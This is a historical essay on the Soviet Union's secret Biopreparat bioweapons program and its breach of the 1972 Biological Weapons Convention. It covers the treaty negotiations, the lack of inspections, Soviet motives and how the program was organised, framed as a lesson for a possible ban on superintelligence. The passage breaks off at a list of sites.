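# Biopreparat: the Soviet Union's secret breach of the biological weapons ban it sponsored, and what it suggests about a ban on superintelligence

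## The ban on biological weapons and the states that sponsored it

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. States began signing it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union proposed one of the drafts, signed the treaty, and became one of the three governments that keep the official texts. In the same years, Soviet leaders were expanding a secret program to make the weapons they had agreed to give up, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated program of its kind that any nation has undertaken. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the breach in 1992, first privately to President George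 Bush and then in an interview in Russia, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

The case now comes up in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Supporters of international limits on AI have cited the Convention as proof that hostile powers can cooperate, and sceptics reply that one of those powers cheated from the start.

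### The 1925 Protocol and the taboo on use

A biological weapon kills or sickens people, livestock or crops by spreading living organisms, such as bacteria or viruses, or toxins, which are poisons that organisms make. Toxins act on the body as chemical weapons do, but makers usually obtain them by biological processes, so negotiators had to decide whether to class them as biological or chemical weapons.

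Governments signed the first general ban, the Geneva Protocol, on 17 June 1925, after the gas warfare of the First World War. Its parties, which numbered 146 states in April 2025, promise not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods" in war. Because the protocol belongs to the laws of war, it did not in itself constrain acquisition or stockpiling, as The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) points out. A government could research, produce and store the weapons without breaking the protocol. Several parties, including the Soviet Union, also reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy used such weapons first. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify the protocol for another fifty years.

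A taboo also formed against germ warfare. People follow a taboo because the act seems unthinkable or shameful, and not only because they fear the consequences of breaking it. An early sign of this one appeared at the League of Nations disarmament conference that opened in 1932. The draft before the delegates, quoted in a United Nations legal history, would have had states give up gas "subject to reciprocity" but bacterial methods "unreservedly", meaning even against an enemy who had used them.

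The taboo was on using biological weapons, though, and left states much room to prepare them. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime advocate of a ban, described touring Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, in the 1960s. He came to a building about seven storeys high and saw, close up, that its windows were fake. His guide, a colonel who had taught at Harvard Medical School, told him that the army made anthrax spores inside because they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought the low cost was the problem, since a country with a large nuclear arsenal has little to gain from showing poorer countries a cheaper substitute.

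### From the British draft to the joint text

Britain set out to close the gap the Protocol had left. In July 1968 Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, suggested that the disarmament committee in Geneva consider biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because the obstacles to banning them seemed smaller and international opinion on them clearer. He submitted a working paper that August and a full draft convention on 10 July 1969. He told Parliament the same day that the draft would ban production and possession as well as use, in an answer printed in Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

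The United States was lukewarm at first. A week before Mulley tabled his draft, the American ambassador, James Leonard, told the committee that his government was "not clear in our own minds" whether a separate biological treaty was desirable. According to CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological weapons policy, Nixon had approved a message to the committee with a sentence about the "horror and revulsion" that such warfare arouses, but the version that reached Geneva lacked that sentence. The omission was apparently an accident, but sources in Washington took it as a sign of ambivalence.

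Moscow opposed a separate ban on biological weapons, and on 19 September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies offered the UN General Assembly a rival draft that covered chemical and biological weapons together. The Soviet representative argued that the Geneva Protocol had treated the two as one subject, and that a treaty on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned countries agreed. The Americans answered that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, that many states kept them to deter others, and that those states would not give them up without reliable assurance that their rivals would do the same. They argued that biological weapons presented fewer such difficulties, so a ban on them should not have to wait for one on chemical weapons.

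By then the US government was reviewing its own program. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had asked for the review in the spring, and the National Security Council discussed the results on 18 November 1969. On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare. Research would continue only on defensive measures such as immunisation, and the Pentagon would dispose of its biological weapons stocks. Nixon also backed the aims of the British draft, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. But he renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept the US arsenal.

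Nixon publicly justified the decision by saying that biological weapons had unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable effects. His advisers also doubted that the weapons were of much military use, a judgement that would later shape their view of inspections. He asked for nothing in return and did not make the disposal wait for other governments to do the same. Mulley had made the British proposal more than a year before this announcement, although Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), gives the impression that it came afterwards. Nixon's decision moved the American position from polite interest in the British draft to support for it.

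The talks then stalled for over a year while the Soviet bloc insisted on its combined treaty. On 30 March 1971 the bloc submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. William Rogers, the secretary of state, wrote to Nixon that the Soviets had moved from a position with "propaganda appeal" to serious negotiation. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, passed this on with his own summary, printed as *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The draft did move towards the American position, and both men saw it that way, but neither explained why Moscow had changed its position.

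The Americans agreed to work from the Soviet draft because it contained most of the important ideas in the British one. They planned to resist several clauses implying that the Geneva Protocol already outlawed tear gas and herbicides, both of which US forces were using in Vietnam. On 5 August 1971 the two superpowers submitted separate but identical texts. The General Assembly commended the convention on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining, and states signed it in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972. China had taken no part in the negotiation and did not sign. Its representative at the United Nations called the treaty a "sham".

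### In what sense the Soviet Union was a sponsor

The idea of a separate ban was British, and Soviet diplomats opposed it for most of two years. The Soviet Union can be called a sponsor because of what they did from March 1971 onwards. They wrote the draft from which the final negotiation began, and they worked out the agreed text with the Americans, their co-chairmen on the Geneva committee. The Soviet Union then submitted that text jointly with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland and Romania, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*. Britain held back, although the idea had been its own. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a *Financial Times* report of 6 August 1971 headlined "UK refuses to sponsor germ war ban draft".

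Moscow also wanted a prominent signing ceremony. In a phone call early in 1972, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, pressed Kissinger on whether Nixon would attend. "Moscow is asking me for a reply," he said, according to the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*.

The Soviet Union also became a depositary, together with the United States and Britain. Depositaries keep the Convention's official texts and records, receive each state's ratification, notify the other parties of it, and send out certified copies. This role is clerical and does not include policing compliance. But the Convention could not enter into force until 22 governments, including all three depositaries, had ratified it, so Soviet leaders could have stopped the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying.

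### What the negotiators dropped

Leitenberg, who co-wrote the standard history of the Soviet program, told Congress that American and Soviet negotiators deleted two key provisions from the British draft, a ban on research and on-site verification. Verification here means any agreed or independent way for one party to gain justified confidence that another is complying. If he is right, the superpowers removed the part of the treaty most likely to have exposed cheating, but the drafts support only half of his claim.

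| Matter | British draft, July 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned by Article I | No article bans it; the preamble states the aim of excluding it |
| Research | Banned if aimed at forbidden production | Not banned |
| Making and holding weapons | No producing or acquiring | No developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining |
| Toxins | Not named | Covered |
| Destruction of stocks | Within three months | Within nine months |
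| Complaint by a state that believes itself attacked | To the UN Secretary-General, for investigation | To the Security Council |
| Complaint about any other breach | To the Security Council | To the Security Council |
| Routine on-site inspection | None | None |

Article II of the British draft forbade parties to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of biological weapons, but the Convention does not include this ban. It forbids developing the weapons and does not define where research ends and development begins.

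Leitenberg appears to be mistaken about inspections. The British draft of July 1969 does not provide for them. Britain revised the draft that August, but Kissinger, comparing the British and Soviet drafts in 1971, told Nixon that neither provided for on-site verification. The British plan did include a faster way to investigate an attack, which was later lost. A state that believed it had been attacked with biological weapons could have gone straight to the UN Secretary-General, and an accompanying Security Council resolution would have asked him to prepare in advance to investigate "without delay". Such an inquiry might well have sent investigators to the site, and perhaps Leitenberg had this in mind.

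The British draft would have made little difference to the Soviet case. Its faster route for complaints was open only to a state that claimed to have been attacked, whereas the Soviet breach was developing and producing weapons at home. The draft, like the final convention, sent complaints about such breaches to the Security Council. A research ban would have made more of the Soviet work illegal, but nobody would have had the right to inspect it.

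On 14 August 1969, the Japanese representative proposed that scientists and technologists help the disarmament committee in Geneva study how to verify the production and stockpiling of biological weapons, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1969). The final text of the convention has no system for verifying either.

### What the Convention requires

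Under Article I, the convention's main provision, parties undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

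So the ban on agents depends on their purpose. There is no list of forbidden organisms, and one would be impractical because a laboratory that makes a vaccine against a disease needs the microbe that causes it. The ban therefore covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972, but cheating is hard to prove. A culture of anthrax bacteria may be lawful or a violation, depending on how much there is and what its owners intend. An outsider who finds the culture still has to show that it has no peaceful or protective purpose, which is difficult because the owners can usually claim one.

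Article II gives parties nine months from entry into force to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful uses. It does not require them to declare what they held or to let anyone watch. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes President Gerald Ford as saying, when he signed the ratification in January 1975, that the United States had already destroyed its entire stockpile. A year later, the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to Ford that they were in full compliance as of 26 December 1975, exactly nine months after the Convention took effect. This certification was internal, and other parties had to take it on trust.

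A party that doubts another's compliance has two remedies. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, directly or through the United Nations. Article VI, the treaty's only enforcement procedure, lets a party complain to the Security Council, with "all possible evidence", and obliges every party to cooperate with any investigation that the Council starts. But the treaty's three custodians, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, were all permanent members of the Council, so each could veto a decision to investigate, as could any other permanent member that joined the treaty. Article VII has the same weakness, because it promises assistance to a state endangered by a violation only once the Council has decided that the danger exists. According to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), this promise began in a British paper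 of 1968, dropped out of the draft at one point, and came back just before the negotiations ended.

Article XIII allows any party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Soviet leaders who wanted biological weapons could therefore have pursued them lawfully by staying out of the convention, or by joining and later withdrawing, but either course would have revealed to the world what they were doing.

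### Why Washington did without inspections

During the Cold War, a state could check on a treaty partner without the partner's permission by using national technical means, which were its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. The nuclear arms agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972 relied on these methods. They work well for missile silos, which are large and fixed and can be counted from above, but are much less useful for detecting a weapon that workers can make indoors with equipment that also has civilian uses. Meselson had to walk up to the building at Fort Detrick to see that its windows were fake, and he still needed the colonel to tell him what was inside.

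The remaining option was inspections, and in 1971 Kissinger explained to Nixon why the government did not ask for them. To work, on-site verification would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and biological weapons were of "questionable utility" anyway. All the agencies therefore considered complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". The United States had also already given up its own biological weapons, so a treaty would bind other countries to do the same while requiring almost nothing new of Washington.

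Nixon was reportedly blunter in private. Writers quote him as calling the Convention a "jackass treaty" that meant nothing, and as telling an aide that if somebody used germs on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". On the day of the signing, he and Kissinger talked in the Oval Office for 22 minutes, largely about Vietnam and the coming Moscow summit. The archivists' log, Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13*, also lists the ceremony, with "value" and "timing" as sub-entries. The treaty appears again in the log of another talk that day, Miller Center's *Conv. No. 705-15*. These logs list topics rather than transcribe speech, so they show that the two men discussed the treaty privately but don't confirm the quotations. The remark about nuclear retaliation does fit Kissinger's memorandum. If the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, it had less need to own germ weapons or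 to know for certain that Moscow owned none.

The French representative abstained in the General Assembly partly because he thought the international controls inadequate, although France banned biological weapons by its own law in June 1972. The American agencies' conclusion that a complaint procedure was adequate did not follow from its being the most Washington could get. It would have been adequate only if the weapons were of so little use that hardly anyone would bother to cheat, and the agencies were judging their usefulness to the United States. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Soviet leadership decided at some point between 1969 and 1971 that a much larger program was worth having.

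## Why the Soviet leadership expanded what it had promised to end

The program was about forty years old when Soviet leaders chose to expand it. In 1928 the Revolutionary Military Council issued a secret decree ordering both offensive and defensive work on biological warfare, according to Zilinskas. The council acted on a report from Yakov Fishman, who ran the army's chemical weapons agency and had set up a small laboratory in Moscow to test the idea. The Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol around the same time. The Protocol did not forbid such work, but the government still wanted to appear interested only in defense. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a 1938 speech that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an enemy who used them first, the civilian leaders thought he had been grossly indiscreet.

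After the Second World War the program drew on foreign work. Soviet troops captured staff of Unit 731, Japan's germ warfare unit in Manchuria. Soviet scientists also studied an article and a book, subtitled *Biological Warfare and How to Avoid It*, by Theodor Rosebury, an American who had run a laboratory at Camp Detrick during the war. In interviews for Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the Soviet program, some of its veterans said that Rosebury's writings did more than anything else to persuade the government to build it up in the 1950s.

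Igor Domaradskij, who later worked as a scientist in Biopreparat, said that by the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons program had become so unproductive that the military command considered closing it.

### Decision first, signature second

| Date | The Soviet program | The Convention |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Stagnant, with critics inside the military | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
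| 1970 or early 1971 | A leading scientist urges weapons based on the new biology | Talks deadlocked until March 1971 |
| End of 1971 | The Central Committee approves a massive expansion | The General Assembly commends the text on 16 December |
| April 1972 | Expansion already approved | The Soviet Union signs |
| 1973 | Decrees create a new General Staff directorate to run the program | Awaiting ratifications |
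| March 1975 | Work continues | The Convention enters into force |

The entry for the end of 1971 comes from Leitenberg. If he is right, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion within weeks of the United Nations vote. Zilinskas usually places the decision between 1969 and 1971, but in one passage he puts it at about 1972. He also describes a top-secret 1971 edict that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The current director of an institute that took part has named three governing decrees, the earliest from 1973.

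Leitenberg and Zilinskas both place the approval before the Soviet Union signed the Convention, and the 1973 decrees appear to have set up an organisation to carry out a policy the leadership had already chosen. The date matters because, if the programme began with the 1973 decrees, Soviet leaders decided to violate the Convention only after signing it.

Zilinskas writes that the Soviet Union was already violating the Convention's most important provisions when it signed. It was violating the spirit of its promise, but the treaty was not yet in force, and Leitenberg dates the breach from 1975. The leadership that had approved the program helped make it illegal by ratifying the Convention.

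### Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and the General Staff

Much of the pressure to expand the weapons programme came from biologists, whose field was in a poor state. From the 1930s the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had used doctored data to persuade Stalin that his farming methods would double or triple crop yields. Lysenko rejected Mendel's account of inheritance, the basis of genetics, and the state banned teaching it. Nikita Khrushchev also protected him, so his doctrine held until Khrushchev fell in 1964. His followers kept many senior posts after that. Some geneticists survived by working under false pretences in physics and chemistry institutes, whose directors despised Lysenko. Even so, Zilinskas judges that most Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology.

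Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist with good contacts in the West, could see how far behind Soviet biology had fallen and wanted it to catch up. He had joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Soon afterwards he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons work. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the program, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the country needed modern biotechnology to develop biological weapons. He reportedly modelled his memorandum on one that a physicist had sent to Stalin in 1938 about nuclear weapons, and asked for similar long-term state funding.

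Ovchinnikov was promoting a technology that did not yet exist. Scientists first published experiments joining DNA from different sources in 1972, which by Leitenberg's dating was after the Central Committee had given its approval. At the time of the approval, Soviet biologists had seen only signs that something important was coming. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov's at the Academy, recalled noticing an article in *Nature* in November 1969, and then the news that Congress had put 10 million dollars into genetics.

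As a scientist, Ovchinnikov also needed a military sponsor for his proposal, and he found one in General Yefim Smirnov. Smirnov, an army doctor, had been Stalin's minister of health until 1952 and from 1953 ran the General Staff directorate responsible for biological weapons. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". By the late 1960s Smirnov had to defend his program against officers who complained that it was not "solving problems" and that the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Nixon's decision may have strengthened these critics, since the Americans had also concluded that the weapons were of little military use. Smirnov could use Ovchinnikov's proposal to reply that if old methods were to blame for the poor results, the program needed new science and more money.

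The Politburo was unlikely to examine the case closely. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, told American interviewers that Leonid Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and trembled when an exercise required him to decide on using nuclear weapons. Brezhnev left such matters to the minister of defence, Andrei Grechko. Zilinskas infers that the General Staff made the real choice about biological weapons, and that Brezhnev contributed by letting it be known that he favoured modern biology. Officials conveyed such preferences with the phrase "there is an opinion", and those who heard it carried out the policy without asking questions. Elsewhere Zilinskas writes that the Politburo itself decided. Both accounts can be true if the party leadership formally approved a choice that soldiers and scientists had made.

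### How much of this rests on hearsay

The founding documents are still secret, and the officers who ran the program have said nothing about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Historians have learned most of what they know from scientists in Biopreparat, who did not have the clearance to follow decisions at the top. These scientists picked up what they could from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum and knew its contents only from friends at the Academy.

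Ovchinnikov's best-known remark has a similar history. He is supposed to have said that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Serguei Popov, a former Soviet weapons scientist, repeated this in a 2005 interview. The *Wall Street Journal* had printed another version in 1984, which contrasted vaccines with a virus. Zilinskas concedes that Ovchinnikov may never have said it.

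Danilevich's testimony about Brezhnev's habits is more direct, but it concerns other weapons. It comes from a series of interviews with Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993. Zilinskas estimates that about 90 per cent of what the planners said dealt with nuclear weapons, and the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two published volumes. It is reasonable to think Brezhnev treated germ weapons as he treated missiles, but no witness has described him doing so.

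Archives have not helped much either. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who became a historian of Soviet policy, described a top-secret decree of 17 August 1967 that reviewed the evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological program and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. He looked for the decree in Russian archives and found only a reference to it in the index of a closed file.

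Perhaps the best evidence is a note by the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who met Ovchinnikov in Moscow in June 1985. Ovchinnikov told him that he had obtained Brezhnev's personal backing to modernise Soviet biology through molecular genetics, for the sake of medicine and agriculture. He did not mention weapons, as would be expected in a conversation with an American. But Lederberg heard the claim directly, and his note supports two parts of the story, that Brezhnev listened to Ovchinnikov and that Ovchinnikov wanted to rescue his science.

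### Fear that the Americans were cheating

The explanation most favourable to Moscow is that Soviet leaders thought Nixon was lying. In that case, both governments faced a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but abandons it if it believes the other is cheating.

All the scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend KGB briefings, where speakers said that the United States was cheating on the ban by developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some found the briefings slanted and crude in their appeal to patriotic duty. Zilinskas thinks that military planners may have believed the claim, because they depended on Soviet newspapers and on reports from the KGB and the GRU, the military intelligence service. The GRU often gave the General Staff inflated figures for American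 forces, which the generals used to get money for the weapons they wanted.

Some facts encouraged the suspicion. The US Army later told Congress that before 1969 its biological program had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 companies. A suspicious reader could suppose that the work had simply moved out of military laboratories, and this became the standard Soviet story. In November 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college also ran a lead article on the possibility of "ethnic weapons", agents that would harm some populations more than others. Soviet officers would probably have taken it as a sign of official policy, since a Soviet military journal would hardly have printed such a piece without approval. Zilinskas also cites a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals accused the Pentagon of long-running research into "genetic weapons". It appeared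 several years too late to have influenced the decision, though it may repeat an argument that the generals had heard earlier.

In August 1972 the Soviet minister of health, Boris Petrovsky, led a party of four officials around former American weapons buildings that were to become cancer research laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so the buildings were much as the Army had left them. Petrovsky complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. Nicholas Wade, who covered the press conference for *Science*, wrote that the visitors did not seem impressed and wondered whether they suspected that offensive research was still going on, but he was guessing from their manner. By Leitenberg's dating, the Central Committee had approved the expansion more than half a year before the visit, so Petrovsky's disappointment could at most have confirmed a suspicion that others already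 had.

The KGB briefings raise the same problem of timing, because their audience was already working in the program. They show how the state justified the work to its scientists, and a government would have wanted to offer that justification whether or not it was true. Zilinskas thinks senior KGB and GRU officials must have known from the raw intelligence that the Americans had given up their program. But they did not have to pass this on. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence apparently never found a site in the United States where such a program could have been running between 1971 and 1992.

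Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had toured Fort Detrick, mentioned another form of the suspicion in an interview for PBS's *Plague War*. Soviet leaders might have believed that the Americans had stopped but still suspected a trick, because the United States had already developed and tested its weapons and the Soviet Union would remain behind if both countries stopped in 1969. Meselson did not know whether this was true, but he noted that Moscow acknowledged in a 1992 declaration that it had known it was well behind when the Americans stopped. That would have given Soviet leaders a reason to continue even if they thought Nixon was sincere.

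### The double agent's messages

American agencies had been telling Moscow that the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. According to Leitenberg, who calls the scheme "incomprehensibly foolish", after Nixon's announcement in November 1969 they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was continuing a covert offensive biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

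Historians disagree about whether the deception did any harm. Garthoff asked in his article whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The Polyakov of his title was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer who secretly worked for the Americans and was one of the channels for the false reports. Garthoff returned to the subject at a conference in Princeton in March 2001, where he spoke about another double agent, an American sergeant named Cassidy. The FBI had used Cassidy as bait for a Soviet naval attaché in 1959, and he fed Moscow false information about chemical weapons for years. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints a newsletter's report of the talk. According to the newsletter, Garthoff suggested that the operation may have spurred the Soviets to produce more lethal chemical and biological agents. The newsletter adds that it may have encouraged them to violate the Convention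 by making them think the Americans were doing so, but does not make clear whether this last point was Garthoff's or its own.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas themselves wrote in their history of the program that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he thought the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. Both statements can be true, since a false report could have persuaded officials to make more of one weapon without being the reason they had a program. But someone who read only the 2012 article would have blamed the Americans more than someone who read Leitenberg's later testimony.

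Leitenberg bases his conclusion on interviews with former members of the Politburo's staff, Foreign Ministry officials, and scientists who had managed parts of the program. He also had Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, none of which mentions the American messages. He concedes that the papers do not settle the matter, which is unsurprising, because the people who wrote them were dealing with the problems of the late 1980s. The interviews are better evidence, but very few people knew about the decision when the leadership made it, and most of his witnesses were probably not among them.

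The dates do not rule out Garthoff's view. The false messages reached Moscow between late 1969 and the middle of 1971, when Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have been making their case. If Smirnov saw them, he would have found them useful against colleagues who wanted to close his program. But nobody has traced a message from the double agent to Smirnov, the memorandum or any meeting. Smirnov also had other material, since the GRU exaggerated American capabilities without the FBI's help. If the deception had any effect, it probably made an existing argument easier to win.

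### What the scientists and officers stood to gain

The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed almost unanimously that Ovchinnikov was the "big man" behind the new program. Several said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted political influence and money to distribute to the researchers he favoured. This fits how Nikolai Krementsov, a historian of science whom Zilinskas quotes, described the Soviet system. The party-state was the scientists' only patron, so an ambitious researcher had to find supporters among high officials and offer them something they wanted. The outcome also fits, because Ovchinnikov had asked for weapons and got a revival of civilian biology as well. In 1974 the government issued an open edict to speed up biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

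Smirnov's interest was plainer, since he had run the program for nearly two decades and his critics wanted to shut it down. Because the program already existed, it also gave the enthusiasts an office to work from and people whose careers depended on it.

Nearly all the witnesses behind this account were scientists, who saw a good deal of Ovchinnikov and almost nothing of the General Staff, so they may have overstated his role. The account is also comfortable for them, since it presents the founding of a weapons program as a regrettable way to fund good biology. And it explains why the proposal was made, but not why the generals accepted it. To explain their acceptance, Zilinskas points to their habit of copying American technology. Former planners said repeatedly that new Soviet systems were mostly reactions to American ones, and officers used to working this way would have been inclined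 to believe that a new Western science must have a military use.

Meselson told PBS that the Soviet program might have been a "runaway development", known to a small part of the government and never properly reviewed, much as the American program went some 15 years without high-level review before Nixon. He said this guess appealed to him "somewhat", but that "we don't know what the Soviet thinking was". Leitenberg's account makes a runaway beginning unlikely, because the Central Committee approved the expansion. Meselson's explanation is more plausible for the years that followed, when a few officials oversaw the work and hardly anyone else could ask what it was for.

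### Détente and military advantage

A harsher reading is that Brezhnev meant to use improved relations with the West to get ahead of it. Zilinskas considers this possible and cites a remark Brezhnev is said to have made to the Politburo in 1971: "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while." He reportedly added that the Soviet Union needed Western credit and technology but would continue its massive military programs and be ready for a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. A secret weapon based on Western biology, with results due in about ten years, would have suited this plan.

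The quotation comes from an article by Gus Weiss on Soviet theft of technology, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, and it does not mention biological weapons. Brezhnev was also answering colleagues who opposed détente, so he had a reason to sound tougher than he was.

The military reasons for the program do not depend on the quotation. In the early 1970s the General Staff thought that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons and would come out of a nuclear war in better shape. A secret weapon against which the West had prepared no defence might reduce that advantage by killing survivors of the nuclear exchange. China was a second worry. The two countries had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists thought China was the real target because its population was so much larger than the Soviet Union's. Meselson's explanation was that Soviet leaders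 kept the program in case other parts of their armed forces fell short. In any of these cases, Nixon's decision would have made biological weapons more attractive, because the Soviet Union's main rival had just given them up.

If this was the plan, the military carried it out badly. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the Soviet forces produced could not reach the continental United States, except Alaska, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. After nearly two decades of expansion, the program still lacked the capability against the United States that was supposed to justify it. According to the Bangor Daily News, the gaps suggest that Soviet leaders were undecided about how and when to use such weapons. This evidence fits better with a program that scientists and officers kept going for their own reasons than with a plan for superiority, although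 weapons that could not cross the Atlantic could still have reached Europe or China.

Garthoff disputed the broader view that the Soviet Union used détente as a screen. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a study of the CIA's record, he pointed out that the Soviet build-up of missiles and bombers was neither unprecedented nor inconsistent with détente. Moscow added 1,050 strategic delivery vehicles between 1968 and 1972, and the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. In 1976, American hawks were warning of a relentless Soviet drive for superiority just after Soviet leaders had cut the growth of military spending. Garthoff's argument weakens the idea that Brezhnev had a general plan of deception, but it applies less to biological weapons. The missiles were legal and American satellites could count them, whereas the Soviet government had signed a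 ban on biological weapons and kept its program secret even from most of its own officials.

### Little chance of being caught

None of these motives explains why the Soviet Union signed the ban when it could have stayed out and built its weapons legally. Zilinskas lists a high probability that the program would stay secret among the factors behind the decision. There would be no inspections, Moscow could veto any investigation, and the country's large civilian industry making drugs and food supplements from microbes offered a ready cover. Signing therefore hardly constrained the program, while refusing would have drawn attention to it and spoiled one of the first agreements of détente.

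The idea that Soviet leaders expected to avoid discovery is an inference from how well the concealment worked. No document or witness shows that anyone in Moscow estimated the odds of discovery in 1971. A low risk of being caught is also not a reason to want the weapons. The American and British governments faced the same treaty, which had no inspections, and both had already given up their programs. The ease of cheating mattered because some people in Moscow wanted the weapons for other reasons.

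It is also possible that nobody weighed the two decisions together. Diplomats negotiated the treaty, while a handful of officers and scientists planned the expansion under stricter classification than nuclear weapons had. Zilinskas thinks that only a few people, even on the General Staff, knew that the program existed or that anyone was considering expanding it. But the top leaders were responsible for both decisions, and the approval that Leitenberg describes came from the Central Committee under Brezhnev. Somebody at that level must have known that the Soviet Union was about to sign a ban on the kind of program it had just agreed to expand.

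Secrecy also had a military drawback, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. This counts against fear as the main motive, since a government that expected a germ attack would have wanted the Americans to know it could retaliate with biological weapons. After April 1972, the Soviet government could not tell them without admitting that it had broken its word. The weapons were useful only as a surprise, so the state had to hide a program that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

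## How the program was organised and hidden

Biopreparat was officially a civilian enterprise under Glavmikrobioprom, the agency in charge of the Soviet microbiological industry. But *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), by the American weapons analyst Amy Smithson, reports that it answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which paid for it and supplied most of its staff. Smithson has visited 16 of the program's former sites and interviewed more than a hundred of its scientists, but her account of its structure relies heavily on the memoir of Ken Alibek, an army doctor who became Biopreparat's deputy director and defected in 1992.

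### Who gave the orders

General Smirnov, who had headed the 15th Directorate's predecessor, led the new directorate until he retired in 1985. FAS's *15th Main Directorate* names two more generals, Lebedinsky and Yevstigneyev, who directed the military work with him. The directorate had institutes of its own and coordinated their work with Biopreparat's.

The Military-Industrial Commission supervised every Soviet weapon, from the building of the factory to the finished product. Zilinskas thinks it probably had no say in the original decision to expand the program, because so few of the usual weapons officials knew anything about the new biology. Leitenberg, in slides for CISSM (2013), his research centre at the University of Maryland, suspects that it did. They agree that the commission later became crucial to keeping the program going. By Leitenberg's account, the directorate, the commission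 and two or three Central Committee staff members set policy together.

A secret committee with a harmless-sounding name, the Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics, directed the program's science. Smithson places it under the Academy of Sciences, and Zilinskas places it under Glavmikrobioprom. Smirnov, the general who commanded the weapons work, sat on the council from 1975, so he also had a say in the science.

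The Ministry of Agriculture ran its own branch, code-named Ekology, which worked on diseases of livestock and crops. The Ministry of Health had an anti-plague system, a network of institutes that really did guard the country against epidemics. The ministry asked roughly a dozen of these institutes to look for microbes that might make useful weapons. Four or five institutes of the Academy of Sciences also did research for the program. The current director of one of them, which Ovchinnikov used to run, has spoken proudly of this work and calls it "biosecurity".

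These were the main sites, mostly as Leitenberg gives them in his CISSM slides:

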